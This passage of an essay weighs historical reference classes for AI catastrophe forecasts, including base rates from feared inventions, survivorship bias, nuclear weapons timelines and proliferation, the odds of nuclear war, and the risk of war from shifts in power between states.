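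A forecaster can also leave out the prior and ask how high the risk could be without making the record very surprising. If each of the nine categories had a 40 percent chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving all nine would be 0.6^9, or 1 percent. If the risk were 7 percent each, the chance would be about even. So the record is good evidence that feared inventions aren't usually fatal, but it is little help in distinguishing a 7 percent risk from no risk. With 80 separate inventions, a risk of only 5.5 percent each would reduce the chance of surviving them all to 1 percent.

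Freitas-Groff calls the 40 percent figure a 99th percentile, but under his own Jeffreys prior, there is a 1 percent chance that the true risk is higher than about 30 percent. Either way, the limit applies to feared inventions in general, so someone who thinks AI is far more dangerous than explosives can accept it and still expect AI to cause a catastrophe.

The list also reflects some hindsight. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse before the First World War. The closest was the Victorian "coal question", the worry that industrial civilisation would end when coal ran out, but it made almost no impression on the public. Inventions from before 1914 are therefore probably on the list because modern readers can imagine their dangers, and different readers will imagine different dangers.

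### Hazards with estimated odds

Researchers have directly estimated the chance of extinction from some hazards, such as asteroids and biological weapons. Freitas-Groff gives two reasons for comparing AI with these hazards. First, the case that AI could cause extinction rests mainly on argument, so he treats AI as another thing that people have argued could cause it. Second, extinction requires nearly everyone to die at around the same time, and estimates for other hazards indicate how unlikely that is in general.

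These are some of the yearly figures he uses, with the corresponding risk over fifty years.

| Hazard | Chance per year | Chance over fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| Bioterrorism | 1 in 89,000 | 0.056% |
| Biological attack in wartime | 1 in 380,000 | 0.013% |
| Synthetic biology | 1 in 1 million | 0.005% |
| Nanotechnology | 1 in 1 million | 0.005% |
| Asteroid over 10 km across | 1 in 1.5 million | 0.003% |
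| Climate change | 1 in 2 million | 0.0025% |
| Nearby supernova | 1 in 5 million | 0.001% |
| Global pandemic | 1 in 100 million | 0.00005% |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 330 million | 0.000015% |

The figures for synthetic biology, nanotechnology, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes include both extinction and a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover.

Bioterrorism accounts for about 60 percent of the average if every row on Freitas-Groff's full list gets the same weight. His bioterrorism estimate comes from Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who fitted a power law to the deaths from attacks, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. Extending the curve to 8 billion deaths gives the chance of extinction. No attack has come anywhere near that scale, so the estimate depends on the curve holding far beyond the data. Freitas-Groff's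 figure is higher than Millett and Snyder-Beattie's because he left out an adjustment they had made by judgement.

The asteroid and supernova figures look a hundred times too high. One such asteroid every 1.5 million years is hard to reconcile with the geological record, in which the last known impact of that size killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, where Freitas-Groff got the number, gives 1 in 1.5 million as the chance per century, not per year. Correcting both figures lowers the average by less than a tenth, because most of it comes from bioterrorism.

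The average also depends on which hazards are on the list. Freitas-Groff includes a collapse of the vacuum of space, with a yearly chance of at most 10^−660. Adding more hazards this unlikely would lower the average without providing any evidence about AI.

Freitas-Groff expects the class to give too low a figure for AI, because AI could pursue goals. It is hard to kill everyone by accident, but a system with that goal could look for survivors and try another method if the first left some, which an asteroid can't do. His figures fit this argument to some extent, since they put the risk from bioterrorism at more than a thousand times the risk from a pandemic. But the figures come from different sources and methods, so the ratio is weak evidence. A commenter on his forum post considers the argument about goals strong enough to outweigh the comparison.

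The 0.005 percent figure could also be too high, because scientists have good evidence that a large enough asteroid could cause a mass extinction, and nobody has comparable evidence about AI. Freitas-Groff still thinks the figure is more likely to be too low. If 0.005 percent is too low and 5 percent is too high, the two classes leave a roughly thousandfold range. In his replies to comments, he says his own final estimates are higher than the starting estimates in his report.

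### Failed predictions of doom

In *AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argues that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, set off a moral panic that convinced people it would destroy society or the world. He points to Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper warnings. Daily Maverick's *We're not all going to die*, which welcomes Andreessen's essay, mentions clippings about typewriters, radio, cars and air travel. Andreessen concedes that many new technologies did lead to bad outcomes, so he doesn't claim that a panic proves there is nothing to worry about. As quoted in Silicon Republic's *A16z’s Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults*, he also calls people who warn about AI a "cult", which likens their warnings to religious prophecy.

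Landau-Taylor makes a more careful version of the argument. He leaves out religious prophecies because they mostly predicted that Christ would turn the world into a permanent utopia. He starts after 1918, when politicians and writers across the West began to fear that new weapons would end civilisation. In each case since then, he sees experts describing something that really would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then tell the public that it could happen within a decade or two, with much weaker arguments for the date than for the danger.

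He doesn't calculate a probability, but the same formula can be applied to his list. By his account, at least seven such fears spread widely before AI: new weapons between the world wars, nuclear war, nuclear winter, overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution and global warming. Under the Jeffreys prior, seven failures give 1/16, or about 6 percent, which is surprisingly high for an argument against worrying. A sceptic could lower the estimate to 0.05 percent by listing a thousand prophecies, but most would repeat a few ideas, so the low figure would mainly reflect how long the sceptic searched.

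It is also unclear how many of the predictions really failed.

| Warning | What happened |
|---|---|
| The preacher William Miller predicted that Christ would return by 1844 | The date passed |
| The British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted in 1932 that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war | Bombing destroyed many cities, and people rebuilt them |
| The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that overpopulation would cause mass starvation in the 1970s | The population more than doubled, and food became more abundant |
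| Experts warned that computers would fail in 2000 because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year | Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong |
| Writers warned that self-replicating nanomachines could consume the living world, a scenario known as "grey goo" | Nobody has built such machines |

Miller, Baldwin and Ehrlich were wrong. It is hard to know how much damage the year-2000 bug would have done without the repairs, although some countries that prepared much less also had few problems. Warnings about pollution are similarly hard to judge. Landau-Taylor attributes cleaner air and rivers to new equipment that most rich countries made compulsory in the 1970s, and they might not have done so without the warnings.

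The warning about nanomachines hasn't failed, because it concerns what would happen if somebody built them, and nobody has. Most warnings about AI similarly describe what AI far more capable than people would do, and nobody has built that either. The people who gave these warnings may have been wrong about when such AI would arrive, but that prediction is separate from the one about what it would do.

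### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander responded to the argument in 2024 on his blog Astral Codex Ten, after seeing somebody compare fears about AI with old fears about coffee. He argued that one false alarm shows only that false alarms happen, which everyone already knew. In his view, an example that someone went looking for should hardly change anyone's mind, and even a randomly chosen one would be weak evidence compared with everything else people know about whether something is dangerous.

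Alexander also considers whether such examples are meant to remind people of a general pattern of false alarms. But people worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin until these had done a great deal of harm. A sceptic relying on the pattern would have to show that false alarms are more common than missed dangers. Alexander doubts that anyone has shown this, and suspects it may be impossible. He admits that his own side makes similar arguments. For example, Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. That story doesn't show that superhuman AI is possible, just as past fears about coffee don't show that AI is safe.

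This answers a single anecdote well, but it is a weaker answer to Landau-Taylor, who surveys a century of fears and explains why people keep having them. The missed dangers Alexander cites are also much smaller than extinction. Tobacco has killed huge numbers of people without threatening the species, so it is evidence that people overlook serious harm, but little evidence about whether they overlook threats to everyone.

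Still, even a very long record of false alarms isn't a reason to think that a feared technology is safer than one nobody complained about. Suppose 1 in 100 new technologies is disastrous, and every disastrous one draws a warning. If half of the harmless ones draw warnings too, about 2 percent of the warnings are right. If all of the harmless ones do, 1 percent are right. The figure can't fall below that, because every technology now draws a warning and the warnings carry no information. So if Landau-Taylor is right that the public has a huge appetite for stories about the apocalypse, a forecaster should ignore the level of alarm about AI and look at the arguments.

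Landau-Taylor largely agrees. He says each prediction needs judging on its technical merits, and that technology does become more destructive over time. He also thinks the technology of 2026 isn't especially close to destroying civilisation, but he can't infer that from the record of failed predictions.

The record does support distrusting confident dates. Ehrlich predicted famines within a particular decade, and others predicted that rising seas would flood coastal cities by 2015. Careful forecasters usually give a range, but the public may remember only one year. *AI 2027* had to add a note explaining that 2027 was its most likely year for AGI at the time of publication, and that its median dates ran from 2028 to 2032. Landau-Taylor points out that the most cautious writers describe only possible scenarios, so nobody can prove them wrong. Their warnings are harder to dismiss as a result,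 but they also can't build up a record of being right.

The interwar predictions also suggest discounting the scale of a predicted disaster. Baldwin was right that bombers would devastate cities, but the Second World War killed about 7 percent of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century, and Europe recovered. A forecaster who applied this to AI would give more weight to warnings of serious harm than to warnings of extinction.

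### Why no record could include human extinction

None of these classes can include a human extinction, however complete the list, because nobody would be left to record it. If a thousand worlds like ours each developed nine feared inventions, and each invention had a 40 percent chance of ending humanity, about ten worlds would survive all nine. Historians in those worlds would find nine inventions and no extinctions, and would calculate a risk of 5 percent per invention. If the true risk were 0.1 percent per invention, about 991 worlds would survive, and their historians would find the same record.

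On one view, the record is therefore no evidence about the risk, since survivors would see it whatever the risk was. The 40 percent limit then no longer applies, and the Jeffreys estimate returns to its starting value of one half. Nobody should accept even odds on that basis, so the forecaster would need another source for an estimate. On another view, surviving is evidence of low risk, because 99 percent of the surviving worlds in this example are safe. Philosophers disagree about which view is right. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reject the inference from past survival to future safety, mainly because they expect AI to develop unpredictably, an objection that would apply even without the survivorship problem.

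The fossil record provides a check on survivorship bias in estimates of natural extinction risk. In figures Freitas-Groff takes from Ord, the time humans have survived suggests a risk of about 1 in 400,000 a year, and the typical lifespan of a mammal species suggests about 1 in a million. Fossils include species that died out, so survivorship doesn't distort the second figure in the same way. Since that figure is even lower, the natural risk probably is low.

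No other species has left a record of its inventions, so forecasters can't use other species to estimate the risk of extinction from technology. They can look at smaller disasters, where survivors can count the deaths, and at near misses with larger ones. To estimate the risk of extinction from these, they have to assume how quickly disasters become rarer as they get worse, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie did for biological attacks.

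## Using nuclear weapons as a source of numbers

The history of nuclear weapons is unusually well documented, and forecasters can take several numbers from it: how long the first bomb took to build, how far it surpassed earlier explosives, how quickly other states got one, and how likely nuclear war has been since. But nuclear weapons are only one case in the class of feared inventions, so they can't show how often dangerous technologies end in catastrophe.

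Most researchers who compare AI with nuclear weapons are looking for policies, not numbers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make the comparison. Some study how scientists and governments handled nuclear technology in its early years. Others examine how rival states might deter each other, what an international AI agency could do, or how governments should regulate safety at home. Critics object that AI is software and therefore hard to detect, that it has uses across the economy, and that private companies build most of it. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful, because it helps to know that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI.

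That justifies the policy research but not the use of the numbers. The Soviet Union built its bomb four years after the United States. That delay can help predict how quickly AI will spread only if its causes also apply to AI.

### How long the first bomb took

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, in December 1938. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) divides the 6.5 years between this discovery and the test into half a year without serious government involvement, three years of minor support, and three years of major support (the Manhattan Project).

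The bomb therefore took 12, 6.5 or 3 years, depending on when the count starts. Counted from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, these periods end in late 2034, mid-2029 and late 2025. To choose between them, a forecaster has to decide whether ChatGPT was more like the idea of a chain reaction, the discovery of fission, or the start of a fully funded project.

The American programme was also the fastest of the five that tried to build a bomb during the war. The Soviet Union built one almost 11 years after the discovery of fission and Britain almost 14 years after, while Germany and Japan never built one. The median time is therefore Britain's, which is more than twice the American time. The fastest time is the relevant one for predicting when anyone will first build AGI, but it is too optimistic for predicting when a particular company or country will.

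The project's cost suggests how much a government might spend on AI. At its peak in 1944, the project took about 0.4 percent of American GDP, which would be about $120 billion a year today. But the country was at war, and the whole programme cost as much as nine days of the war effort. Money wasn't the only constraint. Ord reports that Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb. Germany was short of exceptional scientists, many of whom had fled the Nazis, and its physicists had wrongly ruled out graphite as a reactor material.

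The heavy spending also began only after physicists had resolved a major doubt. In 1939 Francis Perrin estimated that a chain reaction would need 44 tons of uranium. The next year Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a pound or two of nearly pure uranium-235 might be enough. Their estimate was too low, but it showed that a bomb might be practical. As with Apollo, the three-year figure applies to AGI only if researchers already know roughly how to build it.

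### What experts expected

In 1933 Rutherford called atomic power "moonshine", a remark Stuart Russell likes to cite. The full remark, quoted in *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), concerned only what was possible "with our present knowledge". He was right in that narrow sense, since the experiments of the time used far more energy than they released. His colleague Frederick Soddy had been warning since 1903 that atoms held enough energy for enormous explosions.

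Physicists made a more informative mistake after fission was discovered. According to Badash and colleagues, nuclear physicists in 1939 thought that if anyone made a weapon, it would be the next generation. If a generation is 25 years, they overestimated the wait by a factor of four. But Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction underestimated the wait for AI. A forecaster can't tell from these two errors whether to lengthen or shorten today's experts' timelines.

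The British government's MAUD report of July 1941 made detailed predictions about a uranium bomb, and Ord compares them with what happened. The cost estimates were far too optimistic.

| Quantity | MAUD report, 1941 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the plants | $20 million | At least $870 million |
| Running cost per bomb | $1.4 million | About $97 million |
| Uranium-235 per bomb | 10 kg | 5 or 6 times as much, though less would have worked |
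| Explosive power | 3.6 kilotons | About 13 kilotons |

The physics estimates were right to within a factor of about six, but the cost estimates were 40 to 70 times too low. Underestimating costs, like setting a computing target too low, matters less when growth is fast. If spending on AI triples every year, a 40-fold underestimate of AGI's cost makes the forecast less than three and a half years too early.

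### How big a jump the bomb was

People also cite the bomb as evidence that AI's abilities could increase very suddenly. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures the jump by comparing the energy that different explosives release per kilogram. The calculation can be approximated with round numbers. Gunpowder, which dates from around the year 800, is about half as powerful as TNT, and the best explosive of 1942 was about 1.8 times as powerful. That is a 3.6-fold improvement in about 1,140 years. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, puts the best explosive of 1945 at 4,500 times the power of TNT, or 2,500 times better than the 1942 explosive. At the old rate, an improvement that large would take

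1,140 × log(2,500) / log(3.6) ≈ 7,000 years

AI Impacts also gets about 7,000 years, and still gets more than 3,000 if it leaves out early gunpowder or assumes linear progress.

The jump disappears when the measure is cost.

| Explosive | Cost of energy equal to a ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, production only | $16,800 |
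| Early atomic bombs, including development | $111,000 |
| American weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

The comparison is rough because the conventional prices cover only the explosive material, while the nuclear prices cover the whole bomb. AI Impacts also lacks the long record of prices needed to calculate how many years of progress the bomb represented by this measure. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* instead compares the cost of killing people. By that measure, atomic bombing cost about as much as firebombing during the war, even including development, and about a tenth as much by 1950.

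AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people look hard for ways to improve them and find many small ones. If so, the price of getting AI to do a given job may fall steadily even if some abilities appear suddenly. A steady decline wouldn't be very reassuring, though, since the first atomic bombs transformed world politics even though they weren't cheap.

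The 7,000-year figure is a poor guide to how suddenly AI will improve. The jump happened because atomic nuclei hold far more energy than chemical bonds, and nobody has identified a similar untapped source of intelligence. Grace also points out that the usual nuclear analogy for rapid AI progress concerns a different jump, which happens when a pile of uranium becomes large enough to sustain a chain reaction.

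Suppose each fission causes k more on average. If k is below 1, a single fission leads to 1/(1 − k) fissions in total, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. If k is above 1, the reaction keeps growing until something stops it. AI that helps build better AI could cross a similar threshold, but a forecaster would need an estimate of k for AI research and can't get one from the history of explosives.

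### How quickly other states got the bomb

The time other states took to catch up is relevant to how long the first developer of AGI might keep its lead. Ord gives these dates for the first five nuclear powers.

| Weapon | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |

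The Soviet date for fusion could also be 1955, because the 1953 bomb got most of its energy from fission. Spying probably saved the Soviet fission programme a year or two, so without it the first gap would have been five or six years.

In March 1963, President Kennedy warned that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 there were probably seven, including Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb, and India, which had tested a device. There are nine today. Nuclear weapons spread slowly partly because governments worked hard to limit them, notably through the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and AI has no such controls.

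AI models have spread much faster. Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download, were about a year behind the best closed ones in 2024 and about three months behind in 2025. The Soviet delay was 4 to 16 times as long. But the two gaps measure different things, because each date in the table adds one nuclear power, whereas an open model becomes available at once to everyone with enough computing power.

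Building a bomb is slow mainly because a country needs factories to separate uranium or make plutonium, even if it has stolen the design. Separating uranium took about 60 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget. A finished AI model, by contrast, can be copied. Hatz describes proposals to control advanced chips as states control uranium, but notes that chips are harder to detect and that a released model has no nuclear equivalent. The nuclear dates may therefore be a reasonable comparison for a country that has to build its own chip industry, but not for one that can use another's model.

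Leaks are a closer comparison. Ord estimates that key ideas from the British and American programmes leaked within two months to two years, despite wartime secrecy. The Soviets had a summary of the MAUD report by September 1941, about two months after it was written. He concludes that AI developers can't count on building a large lead and then using it to work on safety. But only the Soviets spied this successfully, and they had many communist sympathisers to recruit.

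*Reflections on making the atomic bomb*, a post on LessWrong, uses the same history to argue that pausing AI would make little long-term difference. It claims that without the Manhattan Project, the bomb would have arrived several years later and several countries would probably have built it at about the same time. But governments had been reluctant to pay for a bomb that might be impossible, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme as soon as Hiroshima showed that one could work. Without an American bomb, other countries might have waited longer to build their own.

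### The yearly chance of nuclear war

People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, which makes them a natural comparison for how long people could live with dangerous AI. In 2019, Luisa Rodriguez averaged several estimates of the yearly risk in Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia*. Some came from superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate predictions.

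| Source | Any nuclear war | War between the US and Russia |
|---|---|---|
| One wartime use in 74 years | 1.4% | |
| Expert survey, 2005 | 2.2% | |
| Expert survey, 2008 (at least a million deaths) | 0.39% | |
| Superforecasters, 2018 | 0.40% | 0.01% |
| Expert survey, 2015 | | 0.24% |
| Study of false alarms, 2013 | | 0.9% |
| Average | 1.1% | 0.38% |

At 1.1 percent a year, the chance of a nuclear war within fifty years is 42 percent. The averages depend on the method, however. Commenters on the study recommended a geometric mean, which lowers the first average to 0.8 percent and the second to 0.13 percent. One commenter also pointed out that there is most reason to trust the superforecasters, who gave by far the lowest figure for a US–Russia war.

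The historical figure is also debatable, because in 1945 no other country could retaliate. If the count starts in 1946, there have been no nuclear wars in 81 years, which gives a yearly risk of 0.6 percent with the Jeffreys prior and 1.2 percent with Laplace's rule. The record is evidence against much higher estimates, since a yearly risk of 3.6 percent would have left only a 5 percent chance of 81 years without a nuclear war. Survivorship bias is less of a problem here than with extinction, because most nuclear wars would leave people to record them.

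Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* criticises estimates of 10 to 25 percent that commentators gave during the war in Ukraine, and suggests that some were meant to push policymakers to act.

Forecasters disagree most about close calls. In 1960, an American warning system mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile attack, which it reported with 99.9 percent certainty. The next year, a bomber broke up over North Carolina, and one of its two bombs went through three of the four steps needed to arm it. The 2013 study in the table used false alarms like the one in 1960 to estimate the risk of accidental war, but its 90 percent confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 7 percent a year.

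Some people conclude from these incidents that the world has been lucky, and others conclude that the safeguards work. Rodriguez notes that many of the false alarms ended when officers found no other sign of an attack, which she considers very weak evidence that the safeguards work.

Counting close calls adds little by itself. The yearly risk is the number of close calls a year multiplied by the chance that one leads to war. A list that Rodriguez cites has 18 accidental close calls, or about one every four years. None led to war, so the Jeffreys prior gives a 2.6 percent chance that the next one will. The yearly risk is therefore 0.6 percent, the same as from counting years without a war. A longer list would hardly change this, because extra close calls that ended safely raise the number per year but lower the estimated chance that each leads to war. A forecaster can get more from close calls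 only by judging how near each came to disaster.

The record of states not using nuclear weapons in war since 1945 is hard to apply to AI. Companies use AI all the time, so there is no similar count of years without use. Unlike a nuclear weapon, AI may also act on its own, a difference that Hatz doesn't list. Governments hold back from using nuclear weapons partly because they fear retaliation, which might not deter an AI system. The same system might also be both the source of the danger and part of the safeguards.

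Nuclear war is also much more likely than human extinction from nuclear war. The experts surveyed in 2008 put the annual risk at 0.011 percent for extinction and 0.39 percent for a nuclear war that kills at least a million people. Dividing the first by the second gives about a 3 percent chance that such a war would kill everyone. The Rethink Priorities average of 1.1 percent is therefore a benchmark for serious AI disasters, or for war between states, but not for human extinction.

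### What early warnings achieved

Szilard is the best-known example of someone who saw a dangerous technology coming and tried to do something about it. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, summarises Katja Grace's conclusions about how much he achieved. Szilard correctly predicted that a chain reaction was possible, that it could make bombs thousands of times more powerful, and that these could matter in the conflict with Germany. Weart, a historian of physics, says that Szilard was the only person concentrating on nuclear energy and secrecy for more than five years.

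Szilard's actions had less effect than his predictions might suggest. He secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934, but this neither kept the idea from spreading nor interested the military. He persuaded several physicists to withhold results, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie published in 1939 anyway, and several countries then started nuclear programmes. Also in 1939, Szilard and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt, who set up a committee that achieved little. The American programme sped up only after Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to ask why the Americans had ignored the MAUD report.

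MIRI concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German programme, though this may not have mattered because the programme was far behind for other reasons. Ord thinks the atomic scientists showed considerable foresight, but doubts that their efforts did good overall. Many of them joined the project because they feared a German bomb, and their work then helped the Soviet Union build one.

Szilard's case suggests that an accurate warning twelve years ahead may not be enough to control a technology, especially when any one research group can publish. AI companies may find it even harder to agree on restraint, since they compete for customers as well as scientific credit. But this is a single case, and people remember Szilard because he was right.

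The atomic scientists also had to judge whether their own work could cause a catastrophe. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, and he and his colleagues did calculations that convinced them it couldn't. They were right, but secrecy ruled out outside review. In 1954, scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory predicted that a fusion bomb would explode with a force of 5 megatons. It was three times as powerful because they had wrongly assumed one of its ingredients would stay inert.

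Ord takes the second calculation as a reason to doubt how safe it was to rely on the first. The same doubt applies to a company's assurance that its AI is safe. Suppose the company's analysis finds no risk, but there is a 5 percent chance that it contains a serious mistake, and that such a mistake would bring a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a mistake alone then creates a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe.

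## Estimating the risk of war from shifts in power between states

The nuclear record gives a yearly risk of war between states but doesn't show whether that risk rises when one state overtakes another. If AI quickly made one country much stronger than its rivals, earlier shifts in power might be a better comparison. Three quarters of the shifts on the best-known list ended in war. But no two great powers have fought each other directly since at least 1953, and counting those peaceful years gives a risk of less than 1 percent a year.

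### Power transition theory

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed power transition theory in *World Politics* (1958). In his account, the strongest state builds an international order that mostly benefits itself and its allies. Another state then grows faster and comes to want different rules. War becomes likely when this challenger is nearly as strong as the leader, because it has a fair chance of winning. Organski's followers put the threshold at 80 percent of the leader's power, which they usually measure by GDP. China's economy is still below 80 percent of America's at market exchange rates, but adjusted for lower Chinese prices, it passed that level more than a decade ago.

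The challenger also has to be dissatisfied. The United States overtook Britain in GDP in the 1870s without a war, and the theory's supporters say this was because Americans were content with the order Britain had built. But researchers have never agreed on how to measure dissatisfaction and rarely include it in their tests, as Jack Levy explains in an *H-Diplo* roundtable (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020). A peaceful transition is therefore easy to explain after the fact but hard to predict.

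Researchers also disagree about when war starts during a power shift. Organski thought the challenger would attack before it caught up, but he and Jacek Kugler later concluded that it attacks afterwards. Levy points out that a rising state usually does better to wait, since it will be stronger later. The declining state has a reason to attack early, while it can still win. This is called preventive war, and it is the part of the subject most relevant to AI.

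### Allison's sixteen cases

Graham Allison of Harvard made the idea famous as "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the rise of Athens and Sparta's fear of it. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. With the Jeffreys prior, the chance that the next case does too is

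12.5 / 17, or 74 percent

This is a risk per transition, and a transition can last for generations. The Ottoman challenge to the Habsburgs is a single case, but its wars run from 1526 to 1699. If a transition lasts fifty years and the risk is the same every year, 74 percent is equivalent to 2.6 percent a year. The yearly figure is 6.4 percent for a transition of twenty years and 1.3 percent for one of a hundred. The remaining risk also falls as peaceful years pass. If there has been no war halfway through a fifty-year transition, the chance of one before the end is 49 percent.

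The count is also less impressive because the cases are long. If any two rival powers had a 1.4 percent chance of war each year, whether or not one was gaining on the other, about three quarters of such pairs would fight within a century. To show that shifts in power cause wars, Allison would need to compare his cases with rivals whose relative strength stayed the same, and his list has none.

The count also depends heavily on what qualifies as a transition.

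| Cases counted | Ended in war | Chance for the next case (Jeffreys prior) |
|---|---|---|
| Allison's list | 12 of 16 | 74% |
| Allison's list plus 14 candidates | 19 of 30 | 63% |
| Cases since 1950, including candidates | 1 of 7 | 19% |
| Chan's one clear transition | 0 of 1 | 25% |
| The same, plus two that Levy adds | 2 of 3 | 63% |

The second and third rows come from *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth* (Hanania 2021), which used a list of further cases that Allison's project was considering. Twelve wars in 16 cases would pass a conventional statistical test for the claim that war is more likely than not, but 19 in 30 would not, because a fair coin gives at least 19 heads in 30 flips about 10 percent of the time.

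Steve Chan, whose book the roundtable discusses, considers America's overtaking of Britain the only clear transition in history. Levy replies that England also replaced the Netherlands as the leading naval and trading power, that France replaced Spain on the European continent, and that wars accompanied both changes. Some of Allison's cases look doubtful by either standard. According to the case file, the Crimean War revealed the weakness behind Russia's rise, so Russia may never have been close to displacing anyone. The file also counts Germany's growing influence in Europe since the 1990s as a peaceful transition, although Germany, Britain and France were allies throughout. Hanania asks why America's replacement of France in Indochina doesn't count.

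Allison's team argues in the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* that selection bias doesn't apply because it tried to find every case since 1500 rather than a sample. But historians don't agree on what counts as a case, which weakens this argument. The team concedes on the same page that there is no established measure of national power, and the 14 candidates suggest that the original list was incomplete.

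Hanania also objects that the list includes only countries that had already come to threaten each other. He compares this to picking out the most aggressive people in a bar and then checking how often they fight. This is a serious problem for a general claim about rising powers, but it matters less for a forecast about the United States and China, which already treat each other as rivals.

Allison agrees that his list is too small for statisticians, and says he wanted "to explore a phenomenon" rather than propose iron laws. The Belfer Center's *Destined for War*, which introduces his book, adds that he wants to prevent a war rather than predict one. But Hanania quotes an article in which Allison wrote that, judging by the historical record, war between the two countries is "more likely than not". This is a statistical claim, so it needs a list that can support it.

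Nuclear weapons are probably the best reason to doubt the 74 percent figure. Most of the wars among Allison's cases happened when a great power could hope to win with acceptable losses, and two nuclear-armed powers can't expect that. Deterrence isn't perfect, since India and Pakistan fought a small war in 1999 when both had nuclear weapons. Still, the recent cases seem much more relevant than the Habsburg ones, even though there are only seven.

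### Counting years without a great-power war

A forecaster can count years instead of transitions. If no great powers have fought each other since 1945, the period without a great-power war is as long as the period without nuclear war. The Jeffreys prior therefore gives the same estimate of 0.6 percent a year (0.5/82), or about 6 percent over a decade.

But American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953. This was a great-power war only if China was already a great power, which is arguable. The next table shows how much China's status matters, and the effect of starting in 1500.

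| Record | Wars | Chance per year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–2026, leaving out Korea | 0 | 0.6% | 6% |
| 1954–2026 | 0 | 0.7% | 7% |
| 1946–2026, counting Korea | 1 | 1.8% | 17% |
| 1500–2026, at two wars a century | About 10 | 2% | 18% |
| 1500–2026, wars in Allison's cases | About 20 | 3.9% | 33% |

Counting the Korean War triples the estimate. Starting the count in 1954, just after the war ended, reduces the estimate to almost zero, though only the start date has changed. A forecaster who starts the record at the end of a war should have a reason other than the peace that followed. Nuclear weapons justify starting in 1945 but not in 1954.

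The longer record gives a higher risk, so the main question is whether something changed after 1945. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that war has declined for lasting reasons. Researchers have suggested several possible reasons, including nuclear deterrence, trade, international institutions and democracy. Democracies hardly ever fight each other, but that can't explain why the United States and the Soviet Union didn't. Bruce Russett and John Oneal found that moving from very low to very high economic interdependence reduces the risk of a deadly dispute between two countries by 32 percent. That is too small to explain the whole decline in war since 1945, and trade was at a record high just before the First World War.

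Bear Braumoeller disagrees with Pinker. In *Only the Dead*, he measured how often pairs of countries used force against each other, adjusting for how likely each pair was to come into conflict at all. By this measure, the Cold War was more violent than any other period since 1800 except the world wars. The rate fell around 2000, but only to about the level of the late nineteenth century. He also found no clear decline in how deadly wars are. But great-power wars are such a small share of all conflicts that they could have become much rarer without affecting his results.

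In 2018, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether the long peace was statistically unusual. He modelled wars between states from 1823 to 2003 as if the underlying risk had never changed, and the model quite often produced both the violence of the early twentieth century and the calm that followed. The peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a significant trend. A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. If the risk of a great-power war is 2 percent a year, the chance of 81 years without one is 19 percent, and it wouldn't fall below 5 percent until the 2090s. The record is even less surprising if the Korean War counts as a great-power war.

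Clauset's result shows that the data can't yet distinguish a real decline in war from good luck, so Pinker could still be right, and a forecaster has to give some weight to both explanations. Stephen Clare, who studies great-power war, started, for example, with a 65 percent probability that the risk is still about 2 percent a year and a 35 percent probability that it has fallen for good. The 77 years of peace between great powers by 2022 are much more likely if the risk has fallen, so updating on them roughly reverses the two probabilities. He estimates a 45 percent chance of at least one great-power war before 2100.

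On Clare's numbers, the yearly risk is about 0.4 percent if the decline is real. Combining the two possibilities gives a risk of about 9 percent over a decade, compared with 6 percent from counting years since 1945. His result isn't very sensitive to the starting probabilities. Starting with an 80 percent probability that nothing has changed raises the chance by 2100 to 55 percent, and starting with 40 percent lowers it to 35 percent. But his calculation treats the Korean War as peace, although he describes it as the last war in which soldiers of competing great powers fought.

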